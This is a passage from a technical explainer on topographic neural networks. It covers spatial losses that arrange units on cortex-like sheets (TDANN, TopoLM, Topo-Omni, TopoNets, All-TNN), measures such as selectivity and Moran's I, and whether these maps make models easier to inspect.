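# Topographic neural networks: cortex-like feature maps and whether they make models easier to inspect

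## What a topographic network is and where the idea comes from

A topographic neural network is an artificial neural network in which every unit has a fixed place on a two-dimensional grid, called the *sheet*, and units close together on the sheet respond to similar things. A *unit* is one artificial neuron, which means a single output channel in a convolutional layer or a single hidden dimension in a transformer layer (transformers are the architecture behind most current language models). Some networks have one sheet per layer, and others have a single sheet for the whole model. In most designs the positions matter only during training, when engineers add a *spatial loss* to the ordinary *task loss*. The task loss measures, for example, the error in classifying images or predicting the next word, and the spatial loss penalises neighbouring units for behaving differently. The same model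 trained without the spatial loss is called the *non-topographic control*, and most claims about topography depend on comparing the two.

Neuroscientists built the first such networks to explain why the brain contains maps. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, have since become interested in them for a different reason. If the units that respond to faces are all in one patch, unlike in an ordinary network, an engineer may be able to find that patch and monitor it or switch it off.

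### Why the order of units in an ordinary layer means nothing

Take a layer with $N$ hidden units. Unit $j$ multiplies the input $x$ by its incoming weights $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights $a_j$. The output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j).$$

If units 3 and 7 swap places and each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so $f(x)$ is the same for every input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the argument for any permutation. A layer of 100 units therefore has $100!$ orderings, about $10^{158}$, that all compute the same function, and ordinary training doesn't favour any of them.

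Other architectures have the same freedom, with some restrictions. In a convolutional network, the channels can be reordered, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) points out, but the image layout within each channel is fixed. In a transformer, the hidden units of each feed-forward block can be reordered independently of the rest of the network. The dimensions of the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) cannot be reordered separately in each layer, because all layers read and write the same vector, so *GradMetaNet* (2025) applies one shared permutation across all layers.

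Unit 412 in one training run has no particular relation to unit 412 in the next. To merge separately trained models by combining their weights, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, first had to permute the units of one model to line up with those of the other. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) concludes that a list of "knowledge neurons" identified by index depends on an arbitrary ordering, so it is no use for another copy of the model whose units are in a different order.

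A spatial loss removes most of the freedom to rearrange a network's units. Shuffling the units of a topographic network over its sheet doesn't change the outputs, but it raises the spatial loss because units that behave alike are no longer neighbours. If the loss depends only on distances between units, though, rotating a square sheet by ninety degrees or reflecting it changes neither the outputs nor the loss. Every map therefore has eight equally good versions, and nobody can tell before training which corner will contain the units that respond to faces.

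The permutation argument is also a problem for advocates of topography. If reordering units doesn't change what a network computes, anyone can sort the units of an ordinary trained network into a map without retraining it. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) call this post-hoc topography and object that the underlying representations remain those of the original model. They are right, but this means a tidy map is weak evidence on its own, since it could come from a network that stores its information exactly as any other network does. To show that topographic *training* helps, one needs a difference that sorting alone would not produce.

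### Maps in the cortex

The cortex is a folded sheet of tissue in which nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things. In primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. The preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface, and at points called pinwheels, all the angles from 0 to 180 degrees meet around a centre. Further along the visual pathway, neurons are grouped by the category of thing they respond to. *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists patches for faces, places, limbs and written words in human ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. The best known is the fusiform face area, which responds more strongly to faces than to anything else experimenters have shown it.

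The brain's language network is a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) describes two scales of organisation in this network: the separate regions have very similar response profiles, and some brain-imaging studies have found smaller clusters for verbs, nouns and concrete words.

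The usual explanation for why brains have maps is that they shorten wiring. Connections between neurons take up volume and use energy, and neurons with similar responses tend to need similar connections, so placing them together keeps the connections short. This explanation is widely held but remains a theory. In an artificial network, a weight between two units takes the same memory and arithmetic whatever positions the units are assigned, so no map forms unless the designer builds in a pressure towards one.

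*Topoformer* (2025), which describes an early topographic language model, calls the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than networks without spatial structure. There is some truth to this, but clustering helps neuroscientists partly because of the instrument they use. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons. Face areas show up in scans because face-responsive neurons are clustered. If those neurons were scattered evenly through the cortex, their signals would average out. An engineer can read every unit in an artificial neural network separately, and so has less need of clusters. The case for topographic networks therefore has to rest on something other than how easily neuroscientists found maps in the brain.

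### Measuring selectivity and clustering

*Selectivity* is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category of input than to others. The common measure is a t-value. For a target category $c$ and all other categories $o$,

$$t=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_o}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_c^2}{N_c}+\dfrac{\sigma_o^2}{N_o}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the unit's mean response, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its responses and $N$ the number of inputs. To get these numbers researchers run a *functional localizer*, a fixed contrast between two sets of stimuli. The method comes from brain imaging, where it solves the problem that the same region lies in slightly different places in different people. One much-used visual localizer, fLoc, has 1,440 grayscale images: 288 each of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. A standard language localizer contrasts 160 sentences with 160 strings of nonwords, all of them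 twelve items long.

A unit can have a significant t-value for faces even when its responses to faces and other images overlap heavily. Suppose its mean response is 1.2 to the 288 faces and 1.0 to the other 1,152 images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases. Then $t$ is about 3.8, which is significant, but no one could reliably tell from this unit alone whether a given image showed a face. Four times as many images would double $t$ without any change in the unit. Some studies therefore report d′ (d-prime), the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.25 here and does not grow with the number of images. When thousands of units are tested, some will also reach significance by chance, so Rathi and colleagues, for example, correct their thresholds for the number of tests.

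A *cluster* is a contiguous patch of selective units on the sheet. Their procedure for finding one starts from the most selective unit in a layer and repeatedly adds the most selective neighbour until none passes the threshold, then starts again elsewhere. They discard clusters with fewer than ten units.

To describe a whole map with one number, researchers often use *Moran's I*, a measure of spatial autocorrelation that they have taken over from statistics:

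$$I=\frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, $x_i$ is the value at unit $i$ (for example, its selectivity), $\bar{x}$ is the mean over the sheet, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the $w_{ij}$. Neighbours on the same side of the mean raise $I$, and neighbours on opposite sides lower it. A value near 1 means neighbours are alike, a value near 0 means the arrangement is random, and a negative value means neighbours tend to differ.

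Consider two sheets of sixteen units, eight selective (1) and eight not (0):

```
clustered      scattered
1 1 0 0        1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0        0 1 0 1
1 1 0 0        0 0 1 1
1 1 0 0        1 0 0 1
```

If units that touch at an edge or corner count as neighbours, each sheet has 42 neighbouring pairs. Because half the units have each value, the formula reduces to the matching pairs minus the mismatched pairs, divided by all pairs. The clustered sheet has 32 matches and 10 mismatches, so $I = 22/42$, or about 0.52. The scattered sheet has 20 matches and 22 mismatches, so $I$ is about −0.05.

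A perfect split scores only 0.52 on this sheet because the sheet is so small that a good share of all pairs straddle the border. The same split on a 28-by-28 sheet gives an $I$ of 0.94. A value of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the sheet and the value for a control on the same sheet. Blurring a map also raises its $I$, since it makes neighbours alike by construction. Setting all weakly selective units to zero raises $I$ too, because it creates large flat patches, so Rathi and colleagues compute the measure on unthresholded maps.

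Another measure, *effective dimensionality*, is the number of independent directions over which the layer's activity spreads, regardless of where units sit on the map. It equals $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix and give the variance along each direction. The result is 10 for ten equal nonzero eigenvalues and 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero. Since a spatial loss makes units resemble their neighbours, one would expect it to lower this number. A lower number could mean a cleaner representation or a poorer one.

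### Testing what units do

Selectivity is a correlation, so a unit may respond strongly to faces even if nothing later in the network uses its response. Researchers therefore intervene on units to find out what they contribute.

*Ablation*, which some papers call lesioning or suppression, silences chosen units, for instance by setting their outputs to zero, and measures what the model can no longer do. If the model can no longer recognize faces but still does everything else, those units were necessary for faces and little else. *Activation patching* copies the activations of chosen units from one input's run into another's. For example, a researcher could record the activations of sixteen units while the network processes an image of a dog, insert them while it processes an image of a truck, and measure how much the "dog" score changes. A large change suggests that those units can carry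 the information by themselves. Both tests need a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen units, because interfering with enough units anywhere will affect the results.

Interpretability researchers also have to deal with *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles but far more at nearly right angles, and the interference between them stays tolerable if few features are active at once. As a result, a single unit responds to several unrelated features. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) explains that patching such a unit to study one feature disturbs the others as well. A common remedy is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as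 a few active features from a large dictionary. Engineers apply it after the original model has been trained, and it leaves that model unchanged.

Superposition is a particular problem for topographic networks because a spatial loss arranges units, and under superposition units don't each represent a single feature. The map would look equally smooth whether two neighbouring units both respond to faces or both respond to the same mix of faces, clock dials and dinner plates.

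### A short history

Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map dates from the early 1980s. For each training example, the algorithm finds the unit on a grid whose weights match best. It moves those weights closer to the example and moves the weights of nearby units by a smaller amount, repeating this until the grid forms a smooth map of the data. In 1992 Jacobs and Jordan came nearer to the present approach by giving positions to the units of small networks and penalising large weights in proportion to the distance they spanned. *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) reports that adjacent units in those networks came to have similar tuning.

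Deep topographic networks appeared in 2019 and 2020, when researchers including Hyodong Lee and colleagues looked in image-recognition models for category patches like those in higher visual cortex. Early versions arranged only the later layers on a sheet. By 2024, Margalit and colleagues had built a single model meant to cover both early and higher visual areas.

Topographic language models soon followed. BinHuraib, Tuckute and Blauch presented Topoformer at a workshop in 2024, TopoLM came out later that year, and in January 2025 Deb and colleagues applied the same spatial loss to vision and language models. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) put vision, hearing and language on one continuous sheet. They fine-tuned an existing foundation model, whereas earlier groups had mostly trained small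 networks from scratch.

Most of this work is about how closely a model's maps resemble those of the brain, but a model could match the brain very well and be no easier to inspect than any other. Someone who wants to understand or check a network needs to know whether features are easier to find when they lie in patches, and whether an engineer can ablate one ability and leave the rest intact. They also need to know whether an auditor looking for something the developers did not report can use the map to find anything that the same effort on an ordinary network would miss, and how much the map reduces task performance.

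## Training units to respond like their neighbours

The models of Margalit, Rathi and AlKhamissi and their colleagues process different material (images, text, and video with sound), but all three groups train with nearly the same spatial loss. The loss compares a list of how similarly pairs of units respond with a list of how close together those pairs are on the sheet, and it has no term for faces, verbs or any other category.

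### The loss step by step

Take one layer, $k$, whose $N$ units have fixed positions.

1. Run a batch of inputs through the network and record every unit's activation on every input.
2. For each pair of units, compute the Pearson correlation between their two sets of activations. The $N(N-1)/2$ results form the vector $\mathbf{r}_k$.
3. For the same pairs in the same order, list the inverse of the distance between them on the sheet. This is the vector $\mathbf{d}_k$, in which large numbers mean close together.
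4. Correlate the two lists with each other and turn the result into a loss:

$$SL_k=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{r}_k,\mathbf{d}_k)\bigr).$$

The loss is 0 if similarity of response rises in exact proportion to inverse distance, about 0.5 if the two have nothing to do with each other, and 1 if the relation is perfectly reversed. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=TL+\sum_k \alpha_k\,SL_k,$$

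where $TL$ is the task loss and $\alpha_k$ sets how much the spatial loss of layer $k$ counts. Most designers use one value of $\alpha$ for all layers. Both correlations are differentiable, so the usual gradient methods work on the sum.

Published versions differ slightly. Margalit and colleagues leave out the ½, so their loss runs from 0 to 2, while AlKhamissi and colleagues keep it. Both groups define inverse distance as $1/(d+1)$, which stays finite for units that almost touch.

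Pearson correlation does not depend on the mean or scale of each unit's activations, so a unit whose activations are always twice its neighbour's counts as responding identically.

### Four units in a row

Suppose units A, B, C and D stand in a row, one step apart, and inverse distance is $1/d$ for units $d$ steps apart. Adjacent units have a response correlation of 0.8, units two steps apart 0.4, and the two end units 0.1. Now let B and D swap places, each keeping its weights, so that the row reads A, D, C, B. Each pair's response correlation stays the same, and only the distances change.

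| Pair | Response correlation | Inverse distance in A B C D | Inverse distance in A D C B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 |

In the original order the second and third columns correlate at 0.983, so the loss is ½(1 − 0.983), or about 0.008. After the swap the correlation is −0.036 and the loss is about 0.52. With $1/(d+1)$ instead of $1/d$ the two losses would be about 0.003 and 0.54, so the choice between the two formulas hardly matters here.

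Units keep their positions during training, so a network can lower its spatial loss only by changing its weights. If four units start in the order A, D, C, B, lowering the loss means making A respond more like D, which is next to it, and less like B, which is three steps away. A may have to stop detecting what it detected before, so the spatial loss changes what the network represents.

The loss is also relative, so it would still be 0.008 if every response correlation in the table were a tenth as large (0.08, 0.04 and 0.01). A low spatial loss therefore shows that nearby units are more alike than distant ones, but not whether they are alike enough for one to substitute for another.

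### TDANN: positions first, then training

Margalit and colleagues' 2024 model, the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network for images, with a separate square sheet for each of eight layers. They scaled the sheets to the estimated surface area of matching parts of the human visual system. The sheet they compare with primary visual cortex is about 37 mm on a side, and the one they compare with ventral temporal cortex is 70 mm.

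A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every location in the image. TDANN has a separate unit for each channel at each location, rather than one unit per channel, so a late layer with 512 channels and a 7-by-7 grid of locations has 25,088 units.

This creates a difficulty, because all 49 units of a channel share one filter and training cannot change one of them without changing the rest. If channels 5 and 9 are neighbours in one part of the sheet and far apart in another, making them more alike lowers the loss in the first place and raises it in the second. Margalit and colleagues dealt with this by arranging the positions before the real training began:

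1. They trained the network on the task loss alone.
2. They placed the units so that those responding to nearby parts of the image were near each other on the sheet, as in visual cortex.
3. They chose a small neighbourhood at random, swapped two of its units, and undid the swap if it raised the spatial loss on pictures of striped gratings. They tried 500 swaps in this way before moving to another neighbourhood, and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times.
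4. They froze the positions for good.
5. They reset all the weights to random values.
6. They trained the network again from scratch on the task loss and the spatial loss together.

The gratings stand in for the edge-like waves of activity that cross the developing retina before visual experience begins. Step 5 discards everything the network learned in step 1 and keeps only an arrangement in which smooth maps are possible.

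Step 3 is a form of sorting, so some of the order in the finished maps might come from it rather than from learning. The controls suggest that the spatial loss adds a good deal of order. On a measure of how smoothly preferred edge angle changes across the sheet, TDANN scored 0.64 to 0.83 over five training runs, compared with 0.28 to 0.39 for models trained with $\alpha = 0$ and 0.03 to 0.04 for models with random weights and positions.

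For the task loss, Margalit and colleagues preferred self-supervision to labelled categories. They used SimCLR, which shows the network two altered copies of each image and trains it to represent them alike and to keep them apart from other images. They chose it partly because animals don't learn to see from a thousand categories of labelled pictures, and partly because of its results. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the self-supervised network's map of face selectivity had a smoothness of 0.44 and the network formed category patches, whereas a network trained on labels scored 0.09 and formed none. In the early layer, the two networks' maps of edge angle were much closer in smoothness, at 0.71 and 0.56.

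It is less clear that self-supervision is *necessary*, because these comparisons fix $\alpha$ at a single value. Without the spatial loss, the late layer of the label-trained network had an effective dimensionality of 76.8, against 27.8 for the self-supervised one. The label-trained layer's activity was spread over many more directions, so it may need a stronger spatial loss before neighbouring units respond alike.

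The other choice was between the relative loss described above and an *absolute* loss from earlier work, which averages the gap between each response correlation and the corresponding inverse distance:

$$SL_{\mathrm{Abs}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert r_i-d_i\rvert .$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs. The problem with this version is that it depends on the size of the sheet. For the same four units in their original order, with $1/(d+1)$ as the inverse distance, the absolute loss is 0.20 at a spacing of 1. At a spacing of 0.1, the inverse distances of all six pairs lie between 0.77 and 0.91, and the absolute loss rises to 0.31. For the loss to reach zero at that spacing, even the two end units would have to correlate at 0.77. The relative loss stays below 0.003 at both spacings.

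Margalit and colleagues found the same thing in full-sized networks. Where distances between units were short, the network could minimise the absolute loss only with pathologically high correlations. The late layer's effective dimensionality fell to 6.5, compared with 13.2 under the relative loss and 16.7 in human ventral temporal cortex, and the category patches almost disappeared.

The evidence for using self-supervision and the relative loss is mainly about resemblance to the brain. Nobody has shown that either also gives the map that is easiest for an engineer to use.

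Later groups have kept much of this method. In *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues followed the same six steps with a video network to model a brain area that responds to motion. *TDSNNs* (2025) applies the idea to spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, and compares neighbours by their firing rates and by how closely their pulses coincide. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers trained a ResNet-18 with the relative loss and used its sheet to represent brain tissue. They placed simulated electrode arrays at different positions on the sheet to find where the model's responses best matched recordings from real arrays in a monkey's visual cortex.

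### TopoLM: a sheet for every attention and MLP layer

Rathi and colleagues applied the spatial loss to a language model, TopoLM. It is a transformer in the style of GPT-2 small, with twelve blocks, each containing an attention layer (which moves information between words) and a feed-forward layer, or MLP. They set the hidden dimension to 784 so that each layer's output fills a 28 × 28 grid. With two grids per block, the model has 24 in total. The loss acts on each layer's output before the model adds that output to the residual stream.

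Rathi and colleagues could assign the positions at random, without TDANN's sorting stage, because each hidden dimension in a transformer has its own weights. Changing one unit therefore doesn't force a change in units elsewhere on the sheet.

Rathi and colleagues shuffled the units' positions separately for each layer to prevent the network from reusing one map throughout the residual stream. Dimension 300 of one layer's output is added to dimension 300 of the stream, which the next layer reads. If dimension 300 also had the same position on every sheet, the network could form one smooth pattern early on and pass it to later layers, lowering the spatial loss everywhere without each layer learning its own map. When they trained a version with matching positions, the same pattern of verb and noun clusters did run through the whole network.

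The shuffled version makes more sense as a model of the brain, since the order of layers in a language model has little to do with the layout of the brain's language regions. However, a patch in the top left corner of one sheet has no connection with the top left corner of the next, so an engineer inspecting the model has to find each feature again on all 24 sheets. The version that Rathi and colleagues rejected would be easier to inspect in this respect, although the maps in its upper layers would be partly inherited from lower layers.

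A sheet of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, and comparing all of them on 24 sheets at every training step is slow. Rathi and colleagues instead pick five random neighbourhoods per sheet for each batch and average the loss over them. Each neighbourhood is an 11-by-11 square of units, cut off where it crosses the edge of the sheet. A full square contains 7,260 pairs, so five neighbourhoods cover at most about an eighth of the sheet's pairs. They report that the size and number of neighbourhoods made little difference to either the maps or task performance.

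Training on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text, with $\alpha = 2.5$, took five days on four A100 graphics processors.

### Topo-Omni: adding a sheet to a pretrained model

AlKhamissi and colleagues made Topo-Omni by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an Alibaba model that accepts images, video, sound and text. They started from a pretrained model because training from scratch would have limited Topo-Omni's abilities.

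Treating the existing hidden dimensions as positions on a sheet and applying a strong spatial loss might have damaged what the model had already learned. Instead, a trainable square matrix $W_l$ after each transformer layer maps the layer's activation vector $h_l$ to values on the sheet, $z_l = W_l h_l$. The pseudo-inverse then maps these values back into the model as $W_l^{+}z_l$. $W_l$ starts as the identity matrix plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, so each sheet unit is almost exactly one of the original hidden dimensions. During fine-tuning, each unit can become a mixture of many dimensions.

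If $W_l$ is invertible, its pseudo-inverse is its ordinary inverse, so $W_l^{+}W_l h_l$ equals $h_l$ whatever the values in $W_l$. Training could therefore greatly reduce the spatial loss by changing only the projections, without affecting what the model computes. This resembles sorting the units of a finished network, except that a projection can mix units as well as reorder them. It is again unclear whether training has reorganised the model or only the coordinates in which people view it. One way to find out would be to train the projections with every other weight frozen. New coordinates might still be useful to someone inspecting the model. If only the coordinates changed, that would also help explain how AlKhamissi and colleagues could impose a map with almost no change in benchmark scores.

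To preserve the model's abilities, AlKhamissi and colleagues used *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs. The unmodified Qwen model captioned 4,364 videos in answer to questions such as what action was taking place, and Topo-Omni learned to reproduce those captions. They acknowledge that this is a modest amount of data for a model of this size, and that training on these captions ties the result to the behaviour of one starting model.

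The layout also differs from TopoLM's. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has vision and audio encoders of 32 layers each and a language module of 36. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave every layer a rectangular strip and joined the strips in order of depth. They placed the vision and audio sheets side by side with the language sheet on top. At each training step they sampled 100 neighbourhoods anywhere on this combined sheet, so a neighbourhood could cross the border between two layers, or between vision and language. The spatial loss then drew together units from both sides that responded alike. Before computing correlations, they averaged the activity over two-second windows to match the rate at which brain scanners take images.

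### What α trades off

The spatial loss contains no information about what the network should compute. A network could satisfy it perfectly with smooth waves of activity unrelated to the input's meaning, so a map of recognisable features also requires the task loss. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses.

Rathi and colleagues chose their value of $\alpha$ after an extensive search. Lower values gave too little topography, and higher ones harmed both task performance and the development of meaningful representations. Margalit and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with no organisation at $\alpha = 0$, clear maps at intermediate values, and deterioration at high ones. They settled on 0.25 because several measures of similarity to the brain peaked at or near that value.

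In the video model of Gu and colleagues, the map of preferred motion direction was smooth at $\alpha = 0.5$, broke into many small fragments at 1.25 and became uniform at 2.5. The units responded to a 61.5-degree range of motion directions with no spatial loss, a 49.7-degree range with a weak one and a 68.2-degree range at $\alpha = 0.5$. Training with a different $\alpha$ therefore somewhat changes what the units detect, and a feature found at one setting may not exist in the same form at another.

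The values of $\alpha$ in different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers use task losses with different scales and sum their spatial losses differently. As a rough correction, the last row of the table below gives the size the weighted spatial loss would have if response correlations were unrelated to distance.

| | TDANN | TopoLM | Topo-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | ResNet-18 with random weights | GPT-2-style transformer with random weights | Pretrained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
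| Task loss | Telling images apart without labels | Next-word prediction | Reproducing the original model's captions |
| Sheets | 8, one per layer | 24, two per block | 1 for the whole model |
| Positions | Sorted before training, then fixed | Random in each layer, then fixed | Strips in order of depth, fixed |
| α | 0.25 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Weighted spatial loss with no spatial order | 2 | 30 | 10 |

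Topo-Omni's $\alpha$ is eight times TopoLM's, but its spatial loss initially has about a third of the weight because Topo-Omni averages the loss over one sheet, while TopoLM sums it over 24. Gu and colleagues' $\alpha$ of 0.5 is equivalent to TDANN's 0.25 because TDANN's spatial loss omits the factor of ½ that theirs includes.

The spatial loss also has a large influence early in training and a small one later, once the maps have formed. By the end of training, TopoLM's spatial losses summed to 0.108, or 0.27 after weighting, compared with a task loss of 3.075. By that point, the correlation between units' response similarity and inverse distance averaged about 0.99 across sheets.

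### Global and local constraints

A spatial loss computed over every pair of units on a sheet trains neighbouring units to respond alike and distant units to respond differently. Truong and Hasson call this a *global* constraint. If a network develops two face patches at opposite ends of the sheet, the loss rises because their units respond alike despite being far apart, so training favours merging the patches. A *local* constraint compares only nearby units, so the two patches can coexist.

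The difference between a global and a local loss matters especially for language, because the brain's language network has several separate regions that respond similarly. TopoLM, whose loss never compares units more than ten steps apart, also develops several language clusters in a layer. An engineer who finds one face patch on a sheet has some reason to think there is no other if the loss was global, but very little if it was local.

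Margalit and colleagues also restrict TDANN's loss to neighbourhoods, although Truong and Hasson class TDANN as global. In the late layers, a neighbourhood is 31 mm wide on a 70 mm sheet, about a fifth of the area, so the constraint is close to global. In the layer compared with primary visual cortex, it is 1.6 mm wide on a 37 mm sheet, or about 0.2% of the area.

Even within a small neighbourhood, the relative loss pushes pairs of units that are farther apart to be less alike. Truong and Hasson tested what happens without that push. They trained small image classifiers in which one layer formed an 11-by-11 grid, the same size as a TopoLM neighbourhood. Their local activation loss was the average of $1-r$ between each unit and only its immediate neighbours, of which there are at most eight.

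The local loss did not produce a smooth map. Moran's I was about zero for the control, as expected, and negative for the networks trained with the local loss, which means that neighbours tended to differ. At the strongest setting, about 21% of all pairs of units were almost perfectly correlated, while many of the others had correlations near zero. Truong and Hasson conclude that the networks lowered the average loss through a shortcut, making some pairs of units nearly identical and leaving the rest alone. A global activation loss on the same grid produced very different patterns.

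This suggests that similarity spreads smoothly over a sheet because training pushes distant units apart. However, the evidence is limited to small networks with 121 topographic units. At weak settings, the local loss also left neighbours *less* correlated than in the control, the opposite of what it rewards, so poor training may explain part of the failure. Truong and Hasson did get smooth maps with a local rule that compared neighbours' incoming weights instead of their activations.

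They also object to global losses on principle. If the loss penalises similar units for being far apart, successful training must produce clusters, so finding them is not a discovery. This objection is right about smoothness, and it applies almost as strongly to the neighbourhood version. A high Moran's I in TDANN or TopoLM confirms that the optimisation worked. But the loss doesn't specify which features get a patch, how many patches each one has, or whether the rest of the network relies on them.

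## Smoothing weights, restricting wiring, and drawing maps after training

The loss used to train TDANN and TopoLM compares units' responses, so computing it requires a batch of inputs. Some researchers instead smooth the weights, which requires no inputs, or restrict which units can connect. Others train an ordinary network and fit a map to it afterward. The resulting maps can look similar even when the networks have learned different features.

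### TopoLoss: blurring a weight matrix

Deb and colleagues train their TopoNets with a term called TopoLoss, which they compute from a layer's weight matrix in four steps.

1. They arrange the layer's output units in a rectangle of height $h$ and width $w$, as close to square as the number of units allows. Each unit has $d$ incoming weights, so the matrix becomes a block of $h \times w \times d$ numbers.
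2. They treat this block as a stack of $d$ flat maps, one per input. Each map gives the strength with which one input drives every unit on the sheet.
3. They blur each map by shrinking it by a factor of 3 in both directions and enlarging it to its original size.
4. They compute the cosine similarity between each map $m_j$ and its blurred copy $\tilde{m}_j$ (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths), average over the $d$ maps and reverse the sign:

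$$L_{\text{topo}}=-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\cos\bigl(m_j,\tilde{m}_j\bigr).$$

Blurring hardly changes a smooth map, so the cosine similarity between the map and its blurred copy is close to 1, and the loss is close to its minimum of −1. Training minimises the task loss plus $\tau L_{\text{topo}}$, where $\tau$ has the same role as $\alpha$ in the response-based losses.

Here are three possible sheets of 18 units, with + for a weight of 1 from a given input and − for a weight of −1:

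```
clustered        one pair swapped    scattered
+ + + - - -      + + + - - -         + - + - + -
+ + + - - -      + - + - + -         - + - + - +
+ + + - - -      + + + - - -         + - + - + -
```

Suppose we shrink the sheet by averaging each 3-by-3 square into one number, then enlarge it by copying that number back to all nine units. On the clustered sheet the averages are 1 and −1, so the blurred copy equals the original and the cosine similarity is 1. Swapping one pair of weights changes the averages to 7/9 and −7/9, and the similarity drops to 0.78. On the scattered sheet it is 0.11. Training on the sheet with the swapped pair would push those two weights towards the values around them.

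But a sheet with + everywhere would also score 1. TopoLoss rewards neighbours for being alike, but unlike the response-correlation loss, it has no term that makes distant units differ. Only the task loss keeps the sheet from becoming one large patch, and separate patches for the same feature can coexist, as under other local losses.

Deb and colleagues took the idea for TopoLoss from synaptic pruning, in which the developing brain removes connections it doesn't need. The analogy is loose, since TopoLoss smooths weights without deleting any.

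They tried values of $\tau$ from 0.5 to 50 and applied the loss to different parts of different architectures. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, it acts on every convolutional layer in the residual blocks, with one unit per channel, so a layer with 512 channels has a sheet of 16 by 32 units. Each filter appears only once on the sheet, so TopoLoss avoids the problem that TDANN's sorting stage was designed to solve. But a unit's position on the sheet doesn't correspond to a position in the image.

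In a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, TopoNets applies TopoLoss to the last linear layer of each MLP, whose 768 outputs go straight into the residual stream. In the language models GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT, it applies TopoLoss to the *first* linear layer of each feed-forward block, which has 3,072 hidden units, because earlier research describes these blocks as memories that store knowledge about the world. The language maps in TopoNets therefore show hidden units inside a block, while TopoLM's maps show what each layer adds to the residual stream, so a patch for verbs is a different kind of object in each.

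### All-TNN: no shared filters

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) object that convolutional networks learn by sharing filters across locations, which no brain does, and that they cannot use different features in different parts of the visual field. In their all-topographic neural network (All-TNN), every unit has its own weights for a small patch of the layer below.

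To make a sheet, they unfold the channels at each location into a small square. A layer with four channels at each of 10 by 10 locations becomes a sheet of 20 by 20 units, in which each 2-by-2 square of units covers the same patch of the image. The spatial loss then compares each unit's weights with those of the unit to its right and the unit below:

$$\mathcal{L}_S=\sum_{l}\frac{\alpha_l}{N_l}\sum_{i,j}\frac{D(w_{i,j},w_{i,j+1})+D(w_{i,j},w_{i+1,j})}{2}.$$

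Here $w_{i,j}$ is the vector of incoming weights for the unit in row $i$ and column $j$, $N_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $D$ is cosine distance, which is 0 for weights that point in the same direction. If the loss reached zero, every unit in a layer would detect the same feature, and the layer would be equivalent to a convolution with a single filter. The strength $\alpha$ determines how far the network moves towards that extreme.

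For the published version, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer networks at strengths of 1, 10 and 100 to recognise 565 categories of object. The maps formed in the first few epochs (passes through the training images), and later training mostly refined the tuning of units inside them. Units in the middle of each sheet detected varied features, while those near the edges were much more alike. The design doesn't favour the middle, because the loss treats opposite edges of the sheet as neighbours. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images 30 pixels towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them.

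This is probably because the objects were mostly in the middle of the photographs. Variety in the features raises the spatial loss, so training keeps it where it helps with classification and reduces it elsewhere. The spatial loss therefore affects how many features the network has for each part of the image and where those features go.

### Restricted wiring

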